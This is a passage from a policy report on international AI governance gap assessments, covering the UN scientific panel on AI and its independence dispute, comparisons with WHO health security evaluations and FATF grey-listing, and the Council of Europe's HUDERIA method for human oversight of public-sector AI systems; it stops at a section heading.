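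Self-reporting affects some questions more than others. An official has little influence over the reported share of the population with electricity, because the figure comes from the World Bank. It is harder to check whether the government tells people about automated decisions, because officials may be the only ones who know which systems are in use. Outside consultants and public workshops help only if someone taking part can contradict the ministry.

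Assessors also choose the standard they measure a country against. UNESCO's is easier to defend than most, because 193 governments adopted the recommendation behind its questions, so a country can hardly complain that outsiders imposed it. But the recommendation doesn't set levels, such as how many AI PhDs a country needs, so the team has to judge what is enough. UNESCO also uses the results to plan its own training and advice, so it may notice first the problems it knows how to address.

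A country's AI laws are easier to find than evidence of their results. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country's assessment found strong legal structures, including laws on data protection and cybersecurity, which make El Salvador a regional leader on readiness indicators. The summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) credits Cambodia for legislation that the country was still working on.

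UNESCO anticipated this problem and tells teams to look at how effective a law or strategy is, as well as whether it exists. For many laws and strategies, it asks whether anyone has assessed their "efficacy". The question is useful, but a country can answer yes even if the assessment found that the law had failed. Some simple checks would show more about how a law works in practice, such as how many complaints the regulator received, investigated and upheld last year.

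AI systems are also changing quickly. The UN's scientific panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. That would mean roughly two to three doublings in the year Chile's assessment took. Findings on electricity or schooling stay accurate much longer, but a judgement about whether a regulator can test current AI systems may be out of date by the concluding workshop.

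### The count of 118 countries

The 118 countries that Camelli and de Mooij describe as outside existing initiatives come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body was a group of experts that the UN formed in 2023. What they counted was narrower than people often assume. They took seven texts and processes and checked which of the UN's 193 member states had endorsed or joined each of them:

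- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley summit's declaration (2023)
- the Seoul summit's ministerial declaration (2024)

Seven countries had taken part in all seven, and 118 in none. The other 68 were in between.

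The advisory body chose prominent cross-regional initiatives outside the UN. It left out UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, because almost every country would have counted as taking part. It also left out regional work, so an African Union member got no credit for an African Union initiative.

The choice of sample decided some of the results in advance. Only G7 governments could join a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could ever have belonged to everything. The seven that did are, of course, the G7. The G20 is closed to most countries as well. The regional pattern is still striking:

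| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

A critic could say that anyone who samples rich countries' clubs will find poor countries missing. The advisory body could reply that their absence was its complaint, because governments had negotiated many of the prominent early texts in clubs that most African countries could not join. That reply is sound on representation. Some of the initiatives, including the OECD principles and the Council of Europe's treaty, do accept outsiders, but the advisory body doubted that this would bring in enough countries quickly enough.

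Membership measures representation and very little else. A government could endorse the Bletchley declaration without passing a law or hiring anyone, and a country outside all seven could have a capable regulator. A signature also doesn't show whether a government influenced the text or just accepted it.

The advisory body correctly expected its analysis to be out of date within months. It had found that only 75 countries belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi declaration. Unless at least 13 of those were organisations, some of the 118 countries that had belonged to none of the initiatives must have signed. If the standard is attendance at a global forum, only the 30 or so countries that sent no delegation to Geneva are now left out.

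### Gaps in coordination and money

The advisory body also looked for gaps in coordination and implementation. It listed 27 existing instruments within the UN and related organisations that may apply to AI in particular fields, such as human rights treaties and trade agreements. Of the 27, 23 are binding. It found another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Much of the binding law at the UN level therefore predates AI, and somebody has to work out how it applies.

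The largest implementation gap was funding. The advisory body estimated that AI capacity-building needs $350 million to $1 billion a year, and it found no global fund of that size with the right mandate. The closest alternatives were much smaller or had other purposes. For example, the digital transformation stream of the Joint SDG Fund had financed one project, worth $250,000.

The advisory body made seven recommendations. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution created two of the bodies it had proposed, the scientific panel and the Dialogue, but not the proposed fund. The Dialogue meets once a year, instead of twice as proposed. This uptake looks good for a gap assessment, at least where the remedy cost little, but it's hard to say how much the report itself changed. Governments had promised the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in the same month as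 the advisory body's final report, and they must have negotiated most of the compact before they could read that report.

The UN AI Resource Hub, the website that UN officials expanded at the Geneva meeting, lists the help the UN already offers but not what countries need. A gap assessment requires both, so someone could compare the hub's entries with the needs recorded in UNESCO's and UNDP's country reports. If many reports listed a need for regulator training and the hub had few such courses, the UN would have a specific gap to fill.

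The low share of initiatives that involve more than one body also needs careful reading. It doesn't measure duplication, because a single agency can run a good course on its own. The three readiness frameworks are better evidence of duplication. The hub also counts initiatives without showing their results, so a fellowship that nobody used counts as much as one that trained a country's first AI inspectors.

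### The scientific panel's preliminary report

The 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel first met in March 2026. They wrote their preliminary report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

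The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. It also finds more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and little evidence about how well any of them work. Some of these instruments have no way to measure results, and others measure only inputs.

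In their country assessments, UNESCO and UNDP advise governments to adopt laws, strategies and institutions, but nobody has good evidence about which of these reduce harm. A country could therefore close every gap they identify and be no safer. The panel makes a related criticism of the usual measures of capacity, which count investments, training programmes and institutions. It thinks these measures miss the conditions that make those inputs useful and whether people are gaining or losing skills as they use AI.

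The panel made no policy recommendations, and its co-chairs had little choice, since the General Assembly's resolution calls for a "non-prescriptive" report. The panel can therefore report the assessed level in the gap formula but has to leave governments to set the target.

In practice, it is hard to separate assessment from recommendation. When the panel calls evaluation methods "critically underdeveloped", it implies a standard they should meet. It also says that discussions among AI developers, governments and scientists need more sustained processes, and that a UN platform is a "promising option" for hosting them. A reader could fairly take that as a recommendation, and one that suits the UN. Even so, restricting the panel to assessment seems sensible for now. Governments that disagree about what to do can still use the same estimate of who owns the computing power, and they would be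 less willing to use it if it came with recommendations.

In November 2026 the panel followed up with a short paper on capacity. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network (UNIN), reports that countries can build capacity in more than one way and don't all need to develop advanced models. AI systems built for particular tasks have brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. This supports setting different targets for different countries, like the lower testing target in the example above.

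The paper also recommends, or at least comes close to recommending, that countries measure how well AI systems work in their own languages, using test questions written with native speakers. The preliminary report gives an example from Tigrinya, a language spoken by between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An error like this would put patients at risk even in a country with plenty of computers, an AI strategy and a training programme.

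### The dispute over the panel's independence

The appointment of the panel's members was contested. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that governments approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate, although less than six months earlier governments had agreed by consensus to the resolution that created both. Ukraine abstained over a possible conflict of interest, saying that the expert Russia had nominated helped to manage a state-owned bank.

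Governments agreed that the UN's AI panel should be independent of big technology companies, but disagreed about how independent it should be of governments, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who wrote the paper, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger part in nominating experts, but richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel for government influence. Despite the agreement on companies, four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big technology companies in the US.

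There is a decent argument for including these four members. Much of the knowledge about advanced AI is inside companies, and a panel without it would make mistakes. The four also can't outvote the other 36, but they can influence what the others believe about the technology, so it matters how the panel handles conflicts of interest.

Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution instead, which left the experts to write their own rules. At the climate panel, the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules for conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's arrangement has the advantage of speed, since an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years.

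A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the fullest criticism so far, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Dignum had been a member of the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the whole idea. They say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that outsiders can't check whether anyone has.

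The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that began with money made in technology. It does not give the amounts or any conditions. It has published no declarations of its members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The panel says its members have promised to take no instructions from governments or anyone else, but readers can't learn from that promise who employs the members or what shares they own.

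Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel, with good reason, for smoothing over disagreement. The panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which points some members rejected, or why. A government deciding how seriously to take a risk would find it useful to know if the experts were split 35–5.

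The critics are less convincing on the choice of subjects. They think the report gives most prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, and covers existing harms and inequality thinly. Yet five of the eight headings in its main chapter of evidence cover unequal access, influence over AI development, the conditions that make AI useful, damage to shared reality, and human rights. They also complain that the panel relies on evidence from AI developers, but the estimate of how fast task lengths double is a poor example. It came from METR, a nonprofit research group that doesn't build the models it measures. They are right, though, that the panel should explain how it chose its subjects and weighed evidence from interested parties.

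The panel's secretariat is a further problem. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's office for digital technologies to run it and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN bodies. Staff from several bodies did help, but that office coordinates the secretariat, handles the fundraising and has its own policy aims. To protect the panel, the people who help with drafting answer to its members on content, and the panel states that it had full discretion over what was included. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation and pooled funding, so that no single government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

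Governments and the UN would have to make those changes. The panel could fix the rest itself by publishing its rules, its members' interests and its disagreements. The UK's delegate asked for some of this on the day of the vote, urging the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for much the same thing.

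## What gap assessments changed in health security and financial crime

UNESCO's and UNDP's AI assessments are too new for their long-term effects to be known. Health officials and financial regulators have been assessing countries for longer. A government that volunteers for a health assessment can ignore the results without penalty, but a poor result in a financial crime assessment can put it on a public list that banks worldwide consult.

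### How the Joint External Evaluation works

The International Health Regulations require almost every country to be able to detect and contain disease outbreaks. Governments report on their own capacities every year. Since 2016 they have also been able to request a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in which foreign experts check what officials say about their country.

The paper *Joint External Evaluation* describes a process that begins when a government writes to the World Health Organization (WHO). Officials from health, agriculture, security and other sectors assess their own country. WHO then assembles a team of roughly 8 to 12 outside experts, who read the self-assessment before they arrive. They spend about a week in the country, making field visits and going through the self-assessment with their hosts in 19 separate discussions.

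The current edition dates from June 2022 and has 56 indicators in 19 areas, such as food safety and zoonotic disease, according to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*. Each indicator gets a score of 1 (no capacity), 2 (limited), 3 (developed), 4 (demonstrated) or 5 (sustained).

The scores show a health ministry where it is weak, but not what to do first or who will pay. The country should therefore follow the evaluation with a national action plan for health security, which lists activities to address the weaknesses.

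### How many plans had costs, money and results

Most countries that went through the process wrote a plan. WHO's tracking page, *National Action Plan for Health Security*, records 98 countries with at least one. Together, these countries have written 127 five-year strategic plans and 50 operational plans that run for one or two years. In April 2026, WHO attributed 66 of the strategic plans to its African region and only one to the Americas.

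Published costs are much rarer. *An incomplete picture* (Weets, Eaneff and Katz, 2024) found that by September 2023 only 9 of the 82 countries with a completed plan had published the cost of each item. Other governments may have worked out their costs privately, so the share with costed plans could be higher than 11%. But donors and members of parliament can't easily offer to pay for a laboratory without knowing its price.

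Sierra Leone did cost its plan, with help from WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* reports a total of $291 million for 2018–2022, including $50 million for urgent activities in the first two years. The health ministry then used a WHO tool to match activities with possible funders and identify those that had no funding. The process clarified the funding gap but did not provide money to close it.

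Uganda had its health security evaluation in 2017 and launched a five-year plan in August 2019. About 14 months later, researchers asked officials and their partners about 96 of the plan's activities. *Contribution of the one health approach to strengthening health security in Uganda* reports that 36.5% of the activities were fully funded, 40.6% were partially funded and 22.9% had no funding. Uganda had completed 8.6% of the activities and was still working on 65%.

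The completion rate was only 8.6%, but less than a quarter of the plan's five years had passed, and the pandemic took up more than half of the elapsed time. The funding figures are more worrying, because activities that are still unfunded in the second year are unlikely to be finished by the fifth.

Ugandan officials came to much the same view. They had a plan with 264 activities, too little money and no good way to monitor progress. In 2021 they assessed the country again and wrote a one-year plan with 72 activities, as *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan* describes. Their new scores were also better:

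| Capacity level | Share of indicators, 2017 | Share of indicators, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 10% | 2% |
| 2: limited | 30% | 20% |
| 3: developed | 40% | 47% |
| 4: demonstrated | 20% | 29% |
| 5: sustained | 0% | 2% |

The share of Uganda's indicators at level 3 or higher rose from 60% in 2017 to 78% in 2021. Part of that rise may come from the change of assessors. Foreign experts took part in the 2017 evaluation, but Ugandan officials assessed themselves in 2021, using a newer edition of the questions. COVID-19 had also given the government separate reasons to improve laboratories and surveillance. Uganda probably did become better prepared, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the evaluation or the plan.

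### Whether the scores predicted COVID-19 deaths

The COVID-19 pandemic seemed to offer a test of whether preparedness scores measured anything useful, and the early results looked bad. The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking of preparedness, and later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

Defenders of the scores replied that official death counts were not comparable between countries. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries, which tend to score well, have older populations and record more of their deaths. An invented example shows how large these distortions can be. Two countries have 10 million people each, and the virus kills 5% of the people aged 65 or over it infects and 0.1% of the younger people it infects, with infections spread evenly across ages.

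| | Country A (poorly prepared) | Country B (well prepared) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people infected | 20% | 10% |
| Share aged 65 or over | 3% | 20% |
| Actual deaths | 4,940 | 10,800 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 25% | 90% |
| Recorded deaths | 1,235 | 9,720 |

Country B's preparations halved the infection rate, yet it recorded almost eight times as many deaths as Country A. With A's age structure, B would have had 2,470 deaths, half as many as A. A researcher who compared only the recorded deaths would wrongly conclude that preparedness increases deaths.

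This means that a fair test has to correct for both age and under-reporting, but it doesn't prove that the scores were right. Researchers have set up the comparison in different ways.

*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) uses regressions to compare countries' JEE scores with deaths from communicable diseases before the pandemic and with deaths from COVID-19. Earlier studies had linked higher scores with fewer communicable disease deaths, but COVID-19 then hit countries that people believed were well prepared. Separating the two outcomes allows for the fact that a score may be informative about ordinary outbreaks but not about a pandemic. The regressions adjust for age, national wealth, access to the health system and health spending, which addresses the first distortion in the example. Because the study compares whole countries,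 however, even a strong association could not show that raising a particular country's score would save lives there.

*Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* compares the JEE and Global Health Security Index scores of 42 African countries with reported cases per million people over the first 120 days of each country's epidemic. Limiting the study to Africa reduces the age problem, since most populations there are young, but reported cases are a poor outcome measure. A country with good laboratories scores higher on detection and also finds more of its cases, so a better-prepared country can appear to have a worse epidemic.

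*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* uses deaths in 96 countries. Deaths are harder to miss than mild infections, but a country that registers few of its deaths in normal years will also undercount them in a pandemic. The paper also lists mistrust of scientific evidence among the weaknesses that the pandemic exposed, and a visiting team would struggle to measure that mistrust in a week.

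The simple comparisons from 2020 are therefore weak evidence against the JEE. But its supporters can't claim that the pandemic vindicated it either, and a ministry would be unwise to assume that a score of 4 means it will cope.

### How countries are rated on financial crime

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) reports that in 2022 FATF had 39 members and a secretariat of only 65 people, and that its regional bodies extended its standards to more than 200 economies. FATF is not based on a treaty and its 40 recommendations are not binding, so formally it has no more power over a government than an AI summit does.

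FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations, a form of peer review. Assessors rate each country's technical compliance, meaning whether its laws and rules match each recommendation, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. They separately rate effectiveness against 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities actually confiscate the proceeds of crime. A country with an excellent confiscation law that no prosecutor uses can therefore get a high rating for the law and a low one for the outcome.

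Effectiveness is harder to rate. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on FATF, said it was one of the first international organisations to assess how well laws work as well as whether they exist, but that people disagree about what an effective law looks like. FATF has still given results more weight in its latest round of evaluations, which also has tighter deadlines. Belgium and Malaysia were the first members to go through it (FATF, 2025).

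### The grey list

A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for public listing. It first gets time to fix the problems, normally a year. If it makes too little progress, FATF can place it under "increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a listed country has committed to fix its deficiencies quickly, "within agreed timeframes". It works through an action plan, and FATF updates the list three times a year.

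FATF also has a blacklist of three countries. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.

In October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list, which cut the list from 22 countries to 18. The four countries had been on it for between two and four years, according to dates in *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查*, by the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 (2026). A year earlier, FATF had removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa.

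FATF's deadlines are less strict than they sound. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform at its October 2026 meeting. The deadlines for ten items in Vietnam's action plan had passed in May 2025, and FATF gave it until February 2027 to show concrete improvement before considering its next step. Vietnam must still account for its delay at regular meetings, which no country has to do over an unfinished health plan.

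Many banks become more cautious about grey-listed countries, even though FATF doesn't tell them to stop dealing with those countries, because their own regulators fine them for failing to check customers properly. Morse mentions a $1.1 billion fine for Standard Chartered. Banks can use the list as a guide to risky countries when deciding which customers need closer checks. Payments then become slower and more expensive, and some banks leave altogether. Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement".

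### What the list did to laws

The clearest evidence concerns laws that make it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 countries had strong ones in 2009. Roughly six years later, after the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had started its current system of listing countries, more than 100 did.

Morse compared countries that FATF listed with countries that it did not. Five years on, almost all the listed countries had a strong law, compared with about 25% of the others. None of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, when about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed already did. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

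FATF listed the countries with the worst rules and told them exactly what to fix, so they had more room to improve and a clearer task. That could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of a gap between 25% and nearly 100%. Morse also found that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest, as one would expect if the pressure came from banks.

Events in the Philippines fit this account. Lending from foreign banks hardly changed when FATF first listed the country, but it dropped sharply after FATF threatened a more serious listing. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad then pressed for new legislation, because the extra checks were raising their costs. Zerden points out that governments can't lobby FATF to make the banks stop, since FATF never ordered the banks to act.

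### What the list did to money

If market pressure changes laws, listing should also have a measurable cost. Researchers disagree about how large it is.

Kida and Paetzold's International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), used quarterly data on emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Their main difficulty was that many things besides gray-listing affect how much foreign money enters a country, including US interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings. Counting variations and combinations, they had 2,842 variables to consider.

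They dealt with this by using lasso, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They used it first to find the variables that predict capital inflows, then to find those that predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression that included grey-listing and every variable selected in either step. This reduces the risk of blaming grey-listing for a fall in investment caused by, say, a poor credit rating.

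Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. The interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and individual countries could fall well outside it. Kida and Paetzold mistakenly interpret it as the range that most grey-listed countries experience.

The estimate also rests on few cases. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the final sample had ever been on the list, and the listing periods made up about 0.7% of the observations. The estimate ranges from 4.8% of GDP with the narrowest window around each listing to 8.2% with the widest. Kida and Paetzold got similar results when they added artificial observations that resembled the real ones, but this can't make up for a shortage of actual listings.

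*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall in inflows much lower, at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compares flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list regained only 40% to 70% of what they had lost, probably because banks are quicker to end a relationship than to rebuild one.

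The newer estimate is lower partly because Lagarda and Verastegui set out to isolate what the formal listing adds, and banks may already pull back during the evaluation. The two papers therefore don't flatly contradict each other. But a finance minister would prepare very differently for losing 7.6% of GDP in foreign money than for losing 1.3%.

Earlier results were just as mixed. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing had led international banks to move resources away from the listed countries. Kida and Paetzold estimated that effect at 15–16% of bank inflows, from a sample with only ten grey-listed countries. They also summarise work by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer international payments but sent about as many as before. Two other studies, one of 38 tax havens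 and one of 126 countries, found no consistent effect on banking flows. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results in this field vary with the choice of countries and the definition of a listing.

Listing probably does cause economic losses, which Lagarda and Verastegui found concentrated in emerging economies that are open to trade and foreign capital. The size of these losses remains very uncertain. Listing still affects laws, because a government that fears losing foreign money will act whether or not the loss would have come.

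### Box-ticking and harm to poor countries

Nobody has shown that these changes reduced financial crime. Zerden notes that Morse's book doesn't test whether money laundering or terrorist financing fell, and that Morse herself calls this a crucial subject for further research. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise say their results concern pressure to comply, not a reduction in crime.

The data are a large part of the problem, since successful money laundering doesn't appear in statistics. Terrorism is somewhat easier to study. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later had fewer and less deadly attacks. But she warns that a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably also doing many other things about terrorism.

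This gap in the evidence strengthens the complaint about box-ticking. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A government under pressure will do what gets it off the list, and it can pass a law much faster than it can train investigators. FATF's effectiveness ratings are meant to address this, and they should help if evaluators can tell a working system from one that officials have prepared for their visit. Criminals can also move to channels that banks don't control, such as cryptocurrencies.

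The harm falls heavily on people who had no part in the problem. Morse says that Caribbean countries where four or five international banks used to operate now have one each, and that Vanuatu and Nauru for a time had none willing to serve them. She attributes this partly to FATF and partly to stricter rules on bank capital, which also made small markets less attractive. Families that depend on money from relatives abroad lose out when the last bank leaves. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, other researchers have linked grey-listing with less development aid and less lending from international institutions, so a country may lose support when it needs to pay for reforms.

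The standards also raise a question of fairness. A small group of mostly rich countries wrote them, and a small island state has to pass the same laws as a financial centre even if it has little financial crime. Yet leaked documents from offshore firms have shown that people hide money in the United States, with the help of its trust and property laws. FATF has urged banks to judge customers individually instead of cutting off whole countries, but it has limited means to make them do so because it never ordered them to cut countries off.

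### What followed the diagnosis, and what AI assessments share

Gap assessments in health security and financial crime both show governments what is missing. They differ mostly in what happens afterwards, and the AI assessments by UNESCO and UNDP are much closer to the health security ones.

| | Joint External Evaluation | FATF evaluations | UNESCO's and UNDP's AI assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to take part | Voluntary | Hard to refuse | Voluntary |
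| Outside assessors | Team of 8–12 | Team of peers | Few; mostly local partners |
| Money | None guaranteed | None guaranteed; listing can be costly | None guaranteed |
| Help | Support with writing the plan | Guidance, training and an agreed action plan | Recommendations, some training and advice |
| Deadlines | The country's own | Agreed with FATF, which checks on them | The country's own |
| Market pressure | Little | Strong, through banks | Little |

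The AI assessments lack some of the JEE's advantages, such as a basis in binding regulations and enough foreign evaluators to contradict a ministry. If AI assessments follow the same course, they will produce many plans, but few will have published costs and many will be underfunded. Ugandan officials remedied this by replacing a long list of activities with a short one for the coming year, and any AI ministry could do the same without new funds.

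FATF's kind of pressure would be much harder to reproduce. It depends on banks, which can cause problems for a whole country and face large fines if they ignore risky customers. Suppliers of chips or cloud computing might have similar power over a country that relies on foreign AI, but no regulator fines them for selling to a government with weak AI rules. A similar list for AI would also need a pass mark, and UNESCO's member states have never agreed on one.

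A grey list for AI may not be desirable either. FATF's experience suggests that pressure from a list can spread a standard to almost every country before anyone knows whether it works. The UN's scientific panel found little evidence about which AI governance instruments are effective. If a forum began listing countries now, poor countries would probably pass and pay for the laws needed to stay off the list without knowing whether those laws protect anyone.

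## Turning principles into guidance for institutions

A gap assessment might show a ministry that nobody checks what its agencies' AI systems decide. Most international texts on AI include the principle that people should oversee AI systems, but officials can't apply it until someone has worked out who should check what, and when. At the Geneva session on safety and interoperability, the co-chair from Costa Rica said that the world doesn't need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

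### Human oversight in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI system to flag claims that look fraudulent or mistaken. Before its staff can follow the principle of human oversight, the agency has to turn it into a requirement, then define a role, a procedure and a record.

| Step | What the agency writes down |
|---|---|
| Principle | People should oversee AI systems. |
| Requirement | The agency refuses no claim because of a flag unless an officer has examined the evidence and agrees. |
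| Role | Trained officers decide, and may overrule the system without asking a supervisor. The head of claims answers for the whole arrangement. |
| Procedure | Officers get flagged claims mixed with some unflagged ones. They read the file and note a provisional decision, then look at the system's result and make the final decision. |
| Record | For each claim, the agency keeps both decisions, the reasons, the officer's name and the time taken. |

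Without the requirement, a manager's glance at monthly totals could count as human oversight. The detail about supervisors also matters, because officers will mostly agree with the system if they need permission only to disagree with it.

Reviewing 400 claims a week at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, which four officers could manage if each spent 25 hours a week on reviews. Two officers working the same hours would have only seven and a half minutes per claim and would probably start approving whatever the system suggests. The agency could still document that a person was involved in every decision.

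Somebody also has to read the records. If officers overrule the system in 2% of cases, that could mean the system is very accurate or that officers have stopped checking. The agency can find out by slipping in test claims whose right answers it knows, each with a deliberately wrong system result. If officers first decide 20 of these claims correctly, then switch to the system's wrong answer on 14, their review provides little oversight.

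Because the agency is buying the system, it has to settle some of this in the contract. Officers need to see the reasons for a flag, and the agency needs logs and a way to switch the system off. Without logs, the agency may discover only after a complaint that it can't reconstruct why the system flagged someone.

### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method

Public bodies and companies can use HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method, to assess how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made the original proposal. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), member governments approved the general methodology in February 2025 and more detailed materials for its first stage a year later.

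That opening stage is a risk analysis. Users describe the system's purpose and the people it may affect, work through 34 risk factors, map the possible harms and decide how much further work the system needs. They can then consult the people affected, assess each harm more closely and write a plan to deal with it. They repeat the work when the system or its surroundings change.

Several of the 34 factors fit the benefits agency closely. One is whether an AI system has national reach, as when a government uses it to decide who is eligible for social benefits. Others are whether the people affected are vulnerable, whether operators know enough to intervene, and whether the designers built in a way to override the system. The Council of Europe also warns of an "illusory" sense of oversight, where the system does most of the work and people supervise it in name only. The two overworked officers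 would be a good example.

The risk analysis also includes "zero questions" about whether to use AI for the problem at all. The agency would have to consider whether its existing checks could find mistaken claims with less risk, and whether it has enough staff to manage the risks that AI adds. These may be the most valuable questions in the method if the agency asks them early. Once it has signed a contract, it will be reluctant to conclude that it didn't need the system.

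Teams then judge each possible harm on four variables: scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects, and for how long), reversibility and probability. The Council of Europe lets them choose how to combine the four, and the choice can change the result. In this invented example, the agency rates two harms from 1 to 4, with 4 as the worst:

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability | Total |
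|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few families wrongly lose their rent support | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Nearly all claimants get their money a little late | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

A team that adds up the ratings will deal with the late payments first, while a team that prioritizes any harm rated 4 for scale will start with the rent support. The second rule seems better here, because an evicted family can't easily get its home back. But both teams have followed HUDERIA, so readers who are told only that an agency "used HUDERIA" learn little about which harms it took seriously.

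Users planning a response to a harm should first try to avoid it, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and only then to compensate them. The agency could avoid many wrongful refusals by continuing to pay claimants while officers review a flag. If it did not, it would have to reinstate the rent support and pay the arrears. If a family had already lost its home, compensation might be the only remedy left.

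HUDERIA is weakest on roles. Users should assign each measure to particular people or bodies, but when the Council of Europe published the text in April 2026, it had not yet written the section on roles and responsibilities or the detailed materials on consulting affected people. It planned to finish both during 2026. Until then, agencies have a thorough list of risks but much less help in deciding who should deal with them.

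### What HUDERIA obliges anyone to do

HUDERIA is not binding, and the Council of Europe describes the detailed materials as neither best practice nor minimum standards. Its connection with the Council's AI treaty is less clear. The Council's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*, a report on an expert meeting in February 2026, describes the methodology as supporting the treaty's implementation. But the preface to the detailed materials, which governments approved later that month, states that HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing the Framework Convention".

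The two statements are just about compatible. Countries that join the treaty must manage the risks of AI. They may use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method, as long as they meet the treaty's requirements. An agency could therefore complete every step of HUDERIA without showing that its country has complied with the treaty.

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must also ratify the treaty, which takes effect about three months later, according to the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. This counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

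### Who has used HUDERIA

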